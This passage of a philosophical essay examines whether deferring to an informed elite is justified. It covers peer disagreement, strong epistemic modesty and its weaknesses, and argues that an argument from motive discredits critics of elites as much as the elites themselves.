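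An examiner's motive matters even if it isn't evidence about whether the exam is sound. A judge shouldn't hear her brother's case, even if she would decide it correctly. Brennan cannot consistently dismiss this objection as a genetic fallacy, because his own principle is that we should judge decisions by how people make them. If examiners chose the questions on a voting exam partly to keep power for themselves, his principle would forbid enforcing the results, even if the exam happened to pick the right people.

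### Opponents who disagree

People can also shrink the informed group one opponent at a time, by taking disagreement as a sign of ignorance. Philosophers discuss this in terms of epistemic peers, people one regards as equally likely as oneself to be mistaken about a question. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, sets out the case that two experts who regard each other as peers should withhold belief when they disagree, because neither has any reason to prefer her own belief.

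The easy way to dismiss a peer's disagreement is to decide that the other person isn't a peer. Suppose two economists are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. Over 100 questions they should disagree on about 32, and each should be right on about 16 of those. But if one of them counts every disagreement as her colleague's mistake, she will conclude that he got only about 68 right. He can reach the same conclusion about her. Each will seem to have a long record of the other's errors, although neither has checked any answers.

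In 2007 the philosopher Adam Elga argued that it would be absurd to conclude in this way that one is the better judge. He held that people should give a peer's opinion the same weight as their own, but he thought this seldom applies to disputes such as the one over abortion. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and many related moral and factual questions. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions too, so she doesn't regard Beth as a peer on abortion to begin with. If Ann sets aside her reasoning on those questions as well as on abortion, she may have no clear view left about which of them is the better judge.

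Ann's reason for thinking Beth a poor judge of abortion goes beyond their disagreement about it. But Beth can reason the same way about Ann, and the reasoning favours neither of them. A political commentator who dismisses everyone outside his circle could defend himself in the same way, whether or not his circle knows anything. To justify dismissing his opponents, he needs evidence that doesn't depend on his being right about politics, such as their record on questions that have since been settled.

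### Epistemic modesty

Some people go further than Elga and defend a strong form of epistemic modesty. On this view, people should almost always give their own conviction no more weight than an equally good judge's, and less weight than a better judge's. Imagine two people who are equally good at identifying trees. One is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and the other is 40% sure. A bystander who knew only this would do best to say about 60%. Neither person has any reason to answer differently, since she has no grounds for favouring her own figure except that it is hers. Averaging also tends to reduce error. If ten people make independent errors of similar size, the error in their average will typically be about a third as large as each person's.

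This view makes it harder to dismiss a group of experts by pointing out their motives. Amateur economists can be ideological too, and they know less economics than professionals. So someone who dismisses professional economists as ideological has to show that bias affects them more than it affects him, and by enough to outweigh their greater knowledge.

Strong modesty has problems of its own:

- **It seems to undermine itself.** Most people who have thought carefully about disagreement reject it, so a modest person should apparently reject it too. Defenders reply that many theories run into trouble when people apply them to themselves, and they make an exception for modesty. But that lets them hold out against a majority of their peers, which they tell everyone else not to do.
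- **It doesn't say whom to ask.** In the early 1940s, a specialist in explosives would probably have said that a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones was impossible. A physicist on the Manhattan Project would have said the opposite. To know which of them to believe, a layperson had to know something about the subject.
- **It can count the same opinion twice.** Suppose three people independently put a probability at 80%, 40% and 40%, for an average of 53%. If the second has already moved to 60% after talking to the first, the third will average 80%, 60% and 40% and get 60%.
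- **It could stop people from finding mistakes.** If everyone deferred, nobody would look for evidence that the experts were wrong.

People can avoid the last two problems by keeping two estimates, one based on their own impression and one that also takes everyone else's into account. A researcher can then work for years on an idea that she thinks is probably wrong.

Modesty still divides people into the informed, who are better judges, and everyone else, but it also places demands on the informed. A woman who counts herself among them has to give the opinions of others in the group as much weight as her own, and move towards their view when they outvote her. If she instead decides that those who disagree don't belong in the group, she is using it to support opinions she already had.

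How well an informed group would govern depends partly on whether it knows its limits. Kling says the choice between elites and the public comes down to which is more overconfident. Brennan paraphrases Kling as arguing that an ideal epistocracy would defer to the public on questions democracies answer better, an ideal democracy would defer to the informed on the rest, and the two would do equally well.

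An Econlib summary of Friedman's book *Power Without Knowledge* describes two reasons to worry about the elites, neither of which requires anyone to be vain. In a "spiral of conviction", people who learn a lot from one point of view find contrary evidence less and less plausible. There is also a selection effect, in which people who are sure they can solve social problems are more likely to seek jobs that involve solving them.

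### The critic's own motive

The argument from motive also applies to the critic of elites. He counts himself among the few who see through them, and his wish for standing may partly explain his diagnosis. By his own reasoning, that diagnosis deserves no weight without independent evidence. Mitchell and Tetlock make much the same argument about psychologists who object to questions about their own ideology. They argue that these psychologists either aren't applying their theories to themselves or are claiming a special vantage point without justifying it.

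The critic's own vanity doesn't refute him. If the argument from motive is sound, it discredits his word and the elite's equally, which leaves us where we were before either spoke. If it is unsound, he has lost an argument, but the elite has gained no evidence that it knows more. Either way, his vanity can't show that the people he criticises are informed, and defending them by calling him vain would commit the genetic fallacy in their favour.

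One side may have a stronger motive than the other. A television commentator whose income depends on seeming informed has more motive to believe he is informed than a retired engineer has to believe the commentator isn't. Friedman asks whether a double standard is sometimes justified because one side is more irrational. It could be, but anyone who applies one needs evidence of the difference. Money is only a rough guide, since the engineer may also enjoy feeling that he isn't fooled, and some of the best-known critics of elites have large audiences too.

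Mitchell and Tetlock are open to the same suspicion. A law professor and a psychologist are members of an elite by most definitions, and they have been arguing with researchers on implicit bias since at least 2009, when several of those researchers published a reply addressed to them by name. They would presumably be pleased to see their opponents lose authority. But a reader can accept epistemic parity without trusting them, because the rule requires evidence from both sides and would be just as good if someone else had proposed it.

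Someone who wants other people to defer to him, or wants more votes than they have, needs to give a reason. If his word and the critic's cancel out and there is no other evidence, he hasn't given one, and a critic who says only "don't defer yet" needs no further argument. But a critic who says that the supposed elite is wrong, or that ordinary people know better, also has to support his claim. And where an informed group does have a good record, as the superforecasters do on questions about the next year or so, the critic can't discount that record by pointing out that they are proud of it.
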